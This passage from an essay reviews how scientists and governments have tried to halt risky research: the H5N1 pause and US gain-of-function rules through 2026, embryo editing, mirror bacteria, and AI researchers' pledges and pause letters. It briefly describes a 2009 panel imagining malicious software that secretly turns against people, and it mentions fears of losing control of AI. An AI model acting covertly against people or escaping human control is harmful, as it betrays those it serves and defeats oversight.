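No breach of the pause seems to have come to light, but as in 1974, the evidence of compliance is mostly the researchers' own word. They are easy to believe because few groups could do these experiments, and the leaders of the best-known ones had signed on to the pause. With the press watching, it would also have been embarrassing to publish a new ferret paper based on work done in 2012.

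The signatories promised only that the pause would allow time for discussion and for governments to act, and by that standard they did fairly well. NIH consulted flu researchers from several countries on its draft funding rules in December 2012, and HHS issued the final version on 21 February 2013, so American laboratories had rules before they resumed the research. The pause did fail anyone who hoped it would end this line of research or settle whether the research was worth the risk.

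It is harder to say how much of this the pause caused. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy on dual-use research of concern, legitimate work whose results others could directly misapply to do serious harm. The policy required risk reviews for certain federally funded experiments with 15 dangerous agents, including H5N1. Epstein traces it to a recommendation the NSABB made in 2007. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, called the new funding requirements a direct response to the controversy, and the controversy would have pushed the government to act even without the pause.

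The weakest part of the arrangement was its ending, because the researchers waiting to go back to work were the ones who decided that enough countries had met the conditions. The scientists at Asilomar also voted on their own restrictions, but they replaced their moratorium with a detailed containment scheme. The flu researchers ended theirs with a statement that the rules were ready in some places and nearly ready in others.

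### The funder takes over

After 2012, the important decisions were about federal funding. The US government revised its approach several times, and each time it had to decide which research counted as dangerous and who would identify it.

| Date | Measure | Research it covered | Who identified the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Voluntary pause | H5N1 made more transmissible in mammals | The researchers |
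| February 2013 | HHS funding framework | H5N1 made transmissible through the air between mammals; H7N9 added in August | The funding agency |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible in mammals | The funding agencies |
| December 2017 | HHS review framework | Enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic | The funding agency |
| May 2024 | Government-wide policy | A broader range of pathogens and experiments | Scientists and their institutions, then the funding agency |
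| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Any infectious agent or toxin made more dangerous in one of seven ways | The funding agencies and their grantees |
| July 2026 | Government-wide policy | Much the same seven ways | Scientists and their institutions, with checks by the funder and audits by a separate body |

The 2013 framework set seven conditions for funding. Among other things, the experiment had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and its risks had to be manageable. HHS officials above the agency that wanted to fund the project then had to approve it. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the resulting virus could plausibly evolve in nature. If it could not, a laboratory would be creating a threat that would probably never exist otherwise, to study how to defend against it.

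In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories revived the argument. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that were supposed to be inactivated, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about containment harder to accept. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work could be done safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

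On 17 October the White House stopped funding for the disputed experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. All federal agencies had to comply, so a scientist turned down by one could not get the money from another. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause lasted more than three years, until the government had a new policy, whereas the flu researchers had been ready to end their own moratorium after eight months. During the pause, the government commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, two public symposia and another NSABB report.

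Even so, the funding pause had gaps. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have disputed that this work met the government's definition. The difficulty is partly that the term "gain of function" is broad, which left the funder much room to interpret the definition.

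The framework of December 2017 let funding resume, with an HHS panel to vet the riskiest proposals. The panel could vet only what the funding agencies sent it. According to Britschgi, it reviewed a handful of projects, let almost all of them proceed unchanged, and never saw the Wuhan experiments. It might have received so few cases because few projects were dangerous enough to qualify, or because NIH was reluctant to refer work it wanted to fund.

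The Biden administration tried to clarify the criteria in May 2024. Its policy covered more kinds of research but was narrower than a version proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Epstein objected that the government had dropped the condition about what could evolve in nature. The funding agency still made the final decision on which projects needed the stricter review.

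### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. It broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within about four months. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its own rules for carrying out the 2024 policy, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. Britschgi dates the end of the 2024 policy to January, but that seems inconsistent with NIH still having rules to withdraw in May.

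NIH then searched its existing grants, and in July it suspended at least 40. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Hardly any of the suspended projects involved viruses, although the dispute had been about viruses.

Critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list as much as the microbiologists did. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the fiercest critics, told Britschgi that the NIH officers in charge of virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their projects. He said the list should have included dozens of grants for work on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. Ebright may be right, but the evidence also fits the possibility that these were mistakes. Agencies and staff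 reportedly disagreed about what the order meant, and people applying a broad definition in a hurry can easily stop the wrong experiments. Either way, the government was poor at finding the research it was worried about, despite its ample power to punish.

### The policy of July 2026

The White House policy, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months after its deadline of 2 September 2025. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. "Potential" cases may receive funding only after a new independent body has reviewed the plans and advised that they fall outside the banned group.

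An experiment is in the banned group if it meets two tests. The first is that it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these results:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
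- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The second condition is that the result could have significant negative consequences for society, such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious damage to farming. This condition decides many cases. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test a vaccine, which changes the species it infects. Whether they can use federal money for this depends on how bad the consequences could be, and a footnote allows them to weigh a possible contribution to medical countermeasures. The U.S. government also counts creating mirror organisms as making an agent more harmful, but it leaves purely computational work outside the ban unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern.

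In 2013, the researchers argued that their viruses were worth making because the same viruses might arise naturally first. That year's framework made a version of this argument a condition for funding. The 2026 ban has no exception for viruses that might arise naturally.

The independent body will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security, none of whom may have conflicts of interest. It should normally reach a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It can audit up to a quarter of scientists' negative statements each year. If it audited that many, and every audit of a false statement exposed it, a scientist who filed one false statement a year for three years would have a 58% chance of being caught (1 − 0.75³). The real chance is probably much lower. Everyone who applies for federal life-science money must make such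 a statement, so a quarter of them would be an enormous caseload, and an auditor reading a proposal may not be able to tell what will happen in the lab.

Under the 24-hour rule, scientists must tell the funder, their university's review committee and a designated official at the university. UCSF's informal call to NIH in 1977, weeks after it discovered its mistake, would have fallen well short of this. But the rule still depends on scientists to make the first report. The penalty of up to five years without federal funding also covers failing to recognise a reportable result, so an honest misjudgement could in principle trigger it.

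Institutions can lose their eligibility for just as long. Every new grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so a university that wrongly certifies compliance could be sued for making false claims. A university with hundreds of federal grants therefore has a strong reason to watch all its virologists, including those who might accept the risk themselves.

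The main remaining gap is that the ban does not apply to privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science funds must still look for privately funded work of this kind on its campus and report it to its main federal funder every year. A company with no federal money does not have to report such work. The government warns only that a company's failure to adopt equivalent oversight may count against it if it later seeks federal funding or contracts.

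Journals have even less to do. Besides the optional stricter review, editors may ask authors to describe in a cover letter the precautions they took and the status of any institutional review. Authors must answer if asked.

### What has happened since July

The government gave itself 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the independent body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue agency guidance and a list of foreign entities of concern. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed that NIH's requirements were pending and that the projects NIH had flagged were paused. The government does not appear to have announced the independent body's members, though it may have begun work on the body without saying so. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

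The delay hurts researchers whose projects may prove harmless, because the body that could clear them is not yet known to be operating. It doesn't allow anyone to do the disputed work.

In August NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a broader biosafety policy for hazardous biological research. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet announced a decision.

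### The microbiologists and their critics

Individual researchers began the 2012 pause, and the government introduced the later measures. Scientific societies wrote none of these rules, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has mostly tried to influence government policy. In a letter to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) said the suspensions had halted tuberculosis experiments that scientists had performed safely for more than 40 years. It argued that the work already received close scrutiny and warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of the field.

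When the 2026 policy came out, ASM (2026) said it supported robust oversight but called the definitions too broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work ambiguous, and the penalties high. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, was slightly more positive in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of risking a ban on useful research.

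ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, so its objections need some independent support. Its objection that the policy is vague has such support from Lipsitch, who favours tighter rules. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. ASM's claim that existing scrutiny was sufficient is harder to accept, given how few projects the HHS panel saw.

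Critics also object more broadly that virologists have been the judges of their own research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers who advised NIH on the new policy until the agency let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that the policy should focus on "protecting the public, not protecting the scientists". *More ASM propaganda*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, says that ASM is a large publisher as well as a learned society, and accuses it of avoiding the question of whether to publish dangerous methods. ASM's journal mBio published the 2012 call to end the pause, though with a note that the views were not necessarily the society's.

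The complaint fits the pause well, because the same researchers set its terms and ended it. It also fits the years when NIH both funded the research and decided which projects needed outside review. It fits the redaction dispute less well. The NSABB included security and law enforcement specialists as well as biologists, and even so a majority eventually supported publishing both papers in full. Independent reviewers may agree with the virologists more often than the critics expect. The 2026 policy gives such reviewers a larger role, but they will see most risky projects only if the scientist proposing the work, or an official at the funding agency, recognises the danger first.

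## Calls to halt embryo editing and mirror life

The scientists doing the disputed flu experiments agreed to the 2012 pause themselves, so no one had to deal with a scientist who rejected it. But a scientist rejected the agreement against making gene-edited babies within three years.

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen spot, came into wide use after 2012 and made it possible for ordinary laboratories to edit human embryos. An edit to an embryo can end up in most of the child's cells, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

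In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, chaired the summit's organising committee. The committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Scientists could continue editing embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

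The committee drew a clear line but named nobody to decide when researchers had met the conditions for crossing it. In 2017 an expert panel of the US National Academies loosened the position, concluding that trials might be permissible to prevent a serious disease if there was no reasonable alternative and oversight was strict. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, treated the panel's report as support for his plans.

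### He Jiankui and the people who knew

In March 2017, He Jiankui began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. He edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. He claimed that the edits would make the twins resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child was born in 2019.

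Fertility clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from passing on the virus by treating his sperm, so the edits exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little medical benefit. The experiment would have failed both the 2017 panel's test and the summit's.

Quite a few people had known about it. Jon Cohen, who reconstructed the affair for Science in 2019, described a "circle of trust" that included scientists in China and the United States. Matthew Porteus, a gene therapy researcher at Stanford, heard of the plan in early 2018 and told He Jiankui it was a bad idea. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello objected and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop", according to correspondence that the Associated Press obtained. Mello remained an adviser until after the news broke.

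None of them is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities or the public. Stanford later cleared its own researchers, finding that they had raised serious concerns with He Jiankui. That seems fair by the standards of the time, since nobody had a duty to report him, there was no obvious office to report him to, and scientists normally keep quiet about colleagues' unpublished work. Still, the people best placed to detect the breach did detect it, and nothing happened. In 1980, gossip about Martin Cline at least reached NIH. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report suspicious gene-editing research.

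He Jiankui's employer and the Chinese state imposed the serious penalties. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences. The court found the group had forged ethics documents. The CRISPR Journal, which could do much less, retracted an article on the ethics of embryo editing that He Jiankui and colleagues had published in the week of the announcement without disclosing the trial.

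The consensus probably had some effect on what happened afterwards. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, which may have made it easier for the authorities to act, but it is hard to know how much this mattered to a government that was already embarrassed. Prosecutors had to rely on a general offence because China did not make it a specific crime to implant edited embryos until 2021.

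### From a five-year moratorium to a ten-year one

The organisers of the 2018 summit called the experiment irresponsible, but they also thought it was time to define a path towards proper trials. In March 2019, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg and two of the pioneers of CRISPR, took a firmer position and called in Nature for a global moratorium on clinical use. Their call was addressed mainly to governments. Each country would promise to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plans internationally, and found broad agreement at home. Governments never adopted the scheme.

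In May 2025 two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year suspension of heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies, joined the call. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence for safety, the small number of cases where editing would help while other therapies were advancing fast, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* presents the call as an extension of the moratorium first proposed after He Jiankui's announcement.

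The three organisations' members develop some of those other therapies, so they had a commercial interest as well as a scientific one. Their argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Later reporting also supports their worry about safety. ISCT's list of press coverage includes a June 2026 report in Chemical & Engineering News that base editing, a gentler form of CRISPR that changes single letters of DNA, fixes some mutations in human embryos but creates others. That August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting.

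But the people now pursuing the work don't need these societies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $30 million for research on heritable editing, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among its backers. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) said the three organisations were restating their position that month in response to commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice. The following September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, was testing the technology on cells.

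Laboratory testing of this kind breaks no moratorium. The 2015 committee expressly allowed it and asked for safety data, among other things. A company could do most of the difficult work without violating the consensus, which it would breach only when it transferred an embryo to a woman's womb. In the United States, the main obstacle to that last step is a clause in the federal budget, first passed in 2015 and renewed since, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. The government has little influence through grants, because Congress has since the 1990s barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and researchers now rely on private funds.

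### The warning about mirror life

No one is known to have dissented from the calls to halt work on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution works in small steps and could not flip every molecule at once, so someone would have to build one.

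Until recently, some scientists wanted to create mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to think of bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group hoping to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Commission funded a consortium with similar goals, and that China's main science funder supported work on mirror versions of the machinery that copies and reads genes.

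In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes largely through molecules that fit together, and that a mirror bacterium's molecules often would not fit. For the same reason, the viruses and many of the other predators that keep bacteria in check would struggle to attack it. The bacterium could still feed, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on these alone. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

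Most of the 38 were sceptics at first, and some had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. The Guardian reported at the time that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

The 1975 Asilomar conference recommended weakening dangerous organisms to contain them. Adamala and colleagues rejected this approach for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but once it existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer the dependence away. They therefore recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even contained ones. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They asked for no new restrictions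 on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions the danger. He told BBC Science Focus, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Even if Perrin is right about antibiotics, they could protect patients and perhaps livestock, but not forests. His point about immunity matters more, because the argument that mirror life is dangerous depends on how immune systems would respond to it. Researchers can test this with mirror molecules, without making mirror organisms, and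 the Centre is offering grants for such work.

### What followed the warning

Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. This is again the participants' own account, but it is credible because the field was tiny and its leading members helped write the warning. It's less clear how much the warning itself achieved. Adamala had already changed course before it appeared, because of the private analysis of the risks.

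Several funders in the United States then said that they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, the British government's research funder, went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms.

At the 2025 Asilomar summit, nearly 100 people signed an entreaty that opposed creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it can only advise.

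Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. He thought a ban on research leading directly to mirror life should be completely uncontroversial. Others replied that a broad ban could stop valuable work. That worry is reasonable, but it does not really apply to a ban as narrow as Fady's. Such a declaration would change little today, when nobody admits to wanting to make a mirror organism, but it would help later if a university or a journal had to deal with someone who did.

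After conferences in Paris and Manchester, the organisers of the discussions planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026. No major scientific body appears to have declared a moratorium as a result. In mid-November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, were still trying to give policymakers a shared set of basic facts for a discussion that their publisher, RAND, called "emerging".

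### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Scientists largely agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the steps towards it, such as building a mirror ribosome. The ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. It consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with lengths of RNA, and nobody has yet built a synthetic one, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough for a living cell. A mirror ribosome would let a laboratory produce mirror proteins from mirror genes instead of assembling each one chemically. That would make drug candidates cheaper, but it would also make it easier to produce the full set of proteins that a mirror bacterium needs.

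Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Others see it as a useful tool that is still far from an organism. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 and a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be "just before the final bad outcome", because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk. He wants it far enough back to be safe, while leaving most uses of mirror molecules unrestricted. His company would benefit from the freedom to use them. He also warned that research is already eroding some possible lines while people discuss them.

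One proposal would limit the length of mirror DNA that suppliers can sell, allowing a few genes but nothing close to a whole genome. One advantage is that a manufacturer can measure the length of an order, whereas it cannot easily tell what a customer intends. A length limit would not settle whether to allow mirror ribosomes, since making one takes far less DNA than a whole genome.

### Why the two halts differ

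| | Heritable embryo editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Achieved in 2018, without good evidence of safety | Probably 10 to 30 years away |
| Groups able to do it | Many, since it takes a gene-editing laboratory and a fertility clinic | None |
| Expected benefit | Avoiding some inherited diseases, mainly where embryo selection cannot help | Small, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways |
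| Money | Mostly private in the United States | Largely public so far |
| Forbidden act | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Creating the organism, with the earlier steps in dispute |

On most of these points mirror life is easier to govern, and the most important may be its cost. Cuéllar and colleagues report that creating mirror bacteria sooner than expected might take $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI. A scientist would have to persuade someone to provide that much money, and would have few other options if the largest funders refused. He Jiankui needed far less. But a rich company or a state could pay for the work without applying for a grant. The cost should also fall as the underlying techniques improve. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could reduce the cost and allow more people to try.

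Mirror bacteria are also easier to give up because their benefit is small. The scientists who gave them up could carry on with mirror molecules or synthetic cells, so they lost relatively little. Someone who gives up heritable editing gives up a possible business, and a few families lose a hope of having healthy children who are genetically their own.

The clear line around embryo editing made He Jiankui's breach unmistakable. But the line is only one step before the outcome, where Oehm warns against placing it, and all research up to that point is legitimate. For mirror life, the line can still be drawn earlier. A breach would also matter much more, because one successful laboratory might be enough to cause irreversible damage, while He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk.

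Nobody has yet had to give up a working mirror organism, or a profitable technique that comes close to producing one. Cuéllar and colleagues caution that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would make mirror bacteria possible. A mirror ribosome could give people a reason to protect such work well before anyone can build a mirror organism, especially if companies come to rely on the ribosome to make drugs.

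## Pledges, boycotts and calls for a pause among AI researchers

Companies already rely on the research that AI researchers have tried to limit, and they fund and conduct much of it themselves, so no funder can stop it the way NIH can stop much of American virology. Researchers who wanted limits have mostly appealed to governments, the public or the companies, and have rarely threatened penalties.

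Six attempts before 2026 stand out. Only the first was organised by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised or helped to organise four of the other five.

| Attempt | Organiser | Request | Penalty threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
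| Panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–09 | AAAI's president | More research, and reassurance for the public | None |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | Toby Walsh and FLI | A ban on such weapons | None |
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | FLI | Support for 23 voluntary principles | None |
| Boycott of the university KAIST, 2018 | Toby Walsh | A promise not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | No visits, hosting or joint research |
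| Pause letter, 2023 | FLI | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | FLI | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None |

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel while he was AAAI's president. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and they recruited leading AI researchers to join. The panel's remit, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, included considering whether research guidelines would be worth having. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its association with the recombinant DNA conference.

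The panel was much less worried than the biologists of 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The members suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do, but they did not propose a halt. The chairs pointed out that the biologists had faced a sudden technical advance, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their own progress.

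The panel paid more attention to near-term dangers. It imagined malicious software that would study people for a long time and then secretly act against them, and advised researchers to work on defences before any criminal tried this.

In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. By then a longer-running project had grown out of the panel's work, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. AAAI had looked at long-term dangers early, as critics often ask societies to do, and its experts mostly concluded that people should worry less. That conclusion was defensible given what AI could do in 2009,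 but the outsiders have so far been more accurate about the pace of progress.

### Autonomous weapons and the KAIST boycott

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, worked with FLI on the 2015 letter, which thousands of researchers signed, according to Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. The signatories called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which only governments could impose. Three years later, Walsh said the arms race they had warned of had begun, with prototypes under development in the United States, China, Russia and Britain. By April 2018, twenty-two countries in United Nations talks had backed a pre-emptive ban, but the talks worked by consensus, so a minority could block one.

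That spring Walsh tried a narrower measure, a boycott of KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities. In February KAIST had opened a centre for AI and defence with an arms company, Hanwha Systems. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), Korean media suggested that the centre's projects included armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. The organisers asked KAIST's president for assurances and did not get them. On 4 April, 56 researchers from 30 countries announced the boycott, including the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

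KAIST responded within hours that it had no plans to build such weapons, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Crowder (2018) recounts that Walsh at first thought this left "some questions unanswered" and consulted the other signatories. They called off the boycott on 9 April, citing the president's commitment that KAIST would not research autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

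The quick result owed a lot to the choice of target. The signatories were dealing with one institution, and one person could speak for it. Their demand was specific enough that KAIST could meet it with a single sentence. They also had leverage, because a university that competes internationally needs foreign visitors, collaborators and a good reputation. They didn't have to detect the project, since KAIST had opened the centre publicly and the press had described it.

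Agreeing also required little of KAIST, which kept both the centre and its partner and said it had never intended to build such weapons. If so, the boycott did not change the laboratory's work, though it would have made it more embarrassing to start building them later. The signatories arranged no inspections. Hanwha had promised nothing and could develop weapons without KAIST. Norway had already excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion sovereign fund on ethical grounds in 2008, but ten years later the boycott's organisers said the company was still making cluster munitions.

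Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. The threat did affect many people who had nothing to do with weapons. But boycotting only the laboratory would probably have achieved less, because it was a new defence laboratory with few foreign collaborations to lose.

### From the Asilomar principles to the pause letter

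FLI drew up the 2017 principles at an invitation-only conference at Asilomar. They include cooperation among developers so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and strict control of systems that can improve themselves. Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director. Blue and Hogan (2024) complain in *Getting democracy wrong* that many of the principles are vague and inconsistent. For example, the fourth principle and its neighbour call for healthy exchange and cooperation between researchers and policymakers, without explaining what would make an exchange healthy. Such wording would make it hard to show that a signatory had broken a promise, and no one was responsible for checking.

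In its March 2023 letter, FLI quoted one of the principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care to match its importance, and complained that developers were not doing so.

The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but criticised the letter for missing most of the technical detail. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

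The pause letter had hundreds of times as many signatories as the KAIST boycott, but they had much less leverage. They were addressing every laboratory, so a company that stopped would fall behind any that continued. A pause would have hurt these companies because training better models was their main business. It would also have been hard to verify. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, so outsiders had no clear threshold. They also could not see what a company was training until the company disclosed it.

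The signatories also didn't threaten to stop working for, collaborating with or buying from a company that kept going. Such a threat might well have failed, since the companies could pay for replacements, but it would at least have given them a possible loss to consider.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. They could sign it without changing their plans because it contained no specific request.

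The October 2025 statement went further than the pause letter. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until certain conditions were met instead of until a set date. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton and Bengio and, from well outside the field, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Like the embryo-editing summit of 2015, the statement named nobody to decide when the conditions had been met. Companies continued to develop more capable models. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company began training on 28 August 2026 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

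### Those who refused to sign

The pause letter also divided the field. It cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who replied within days. They argued that FLI was drawing attention to imaginary future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation forcing companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them.

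Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed the pause because they thought it would hold back useful research. LeCun thought it was premature to worry about controlling human-level AI when nobody knew how to build it. Ng added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of catastrophe from AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

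Some of these objections have held up better than others. The argument that very capable systems were too remote to worry about looks weak now that an AI model has solved a problem like Navier–Stokes, although such a proof does not show that people will lose control of AI. Gebru and Bender's point about present harms doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, but it is mainly an argument for addressing those harms as well as pausing, since a company could both pause training and treat its workers better. Ng was right that the letter had no means of enforcement, and the letter partly conceded this by appealing to governments.

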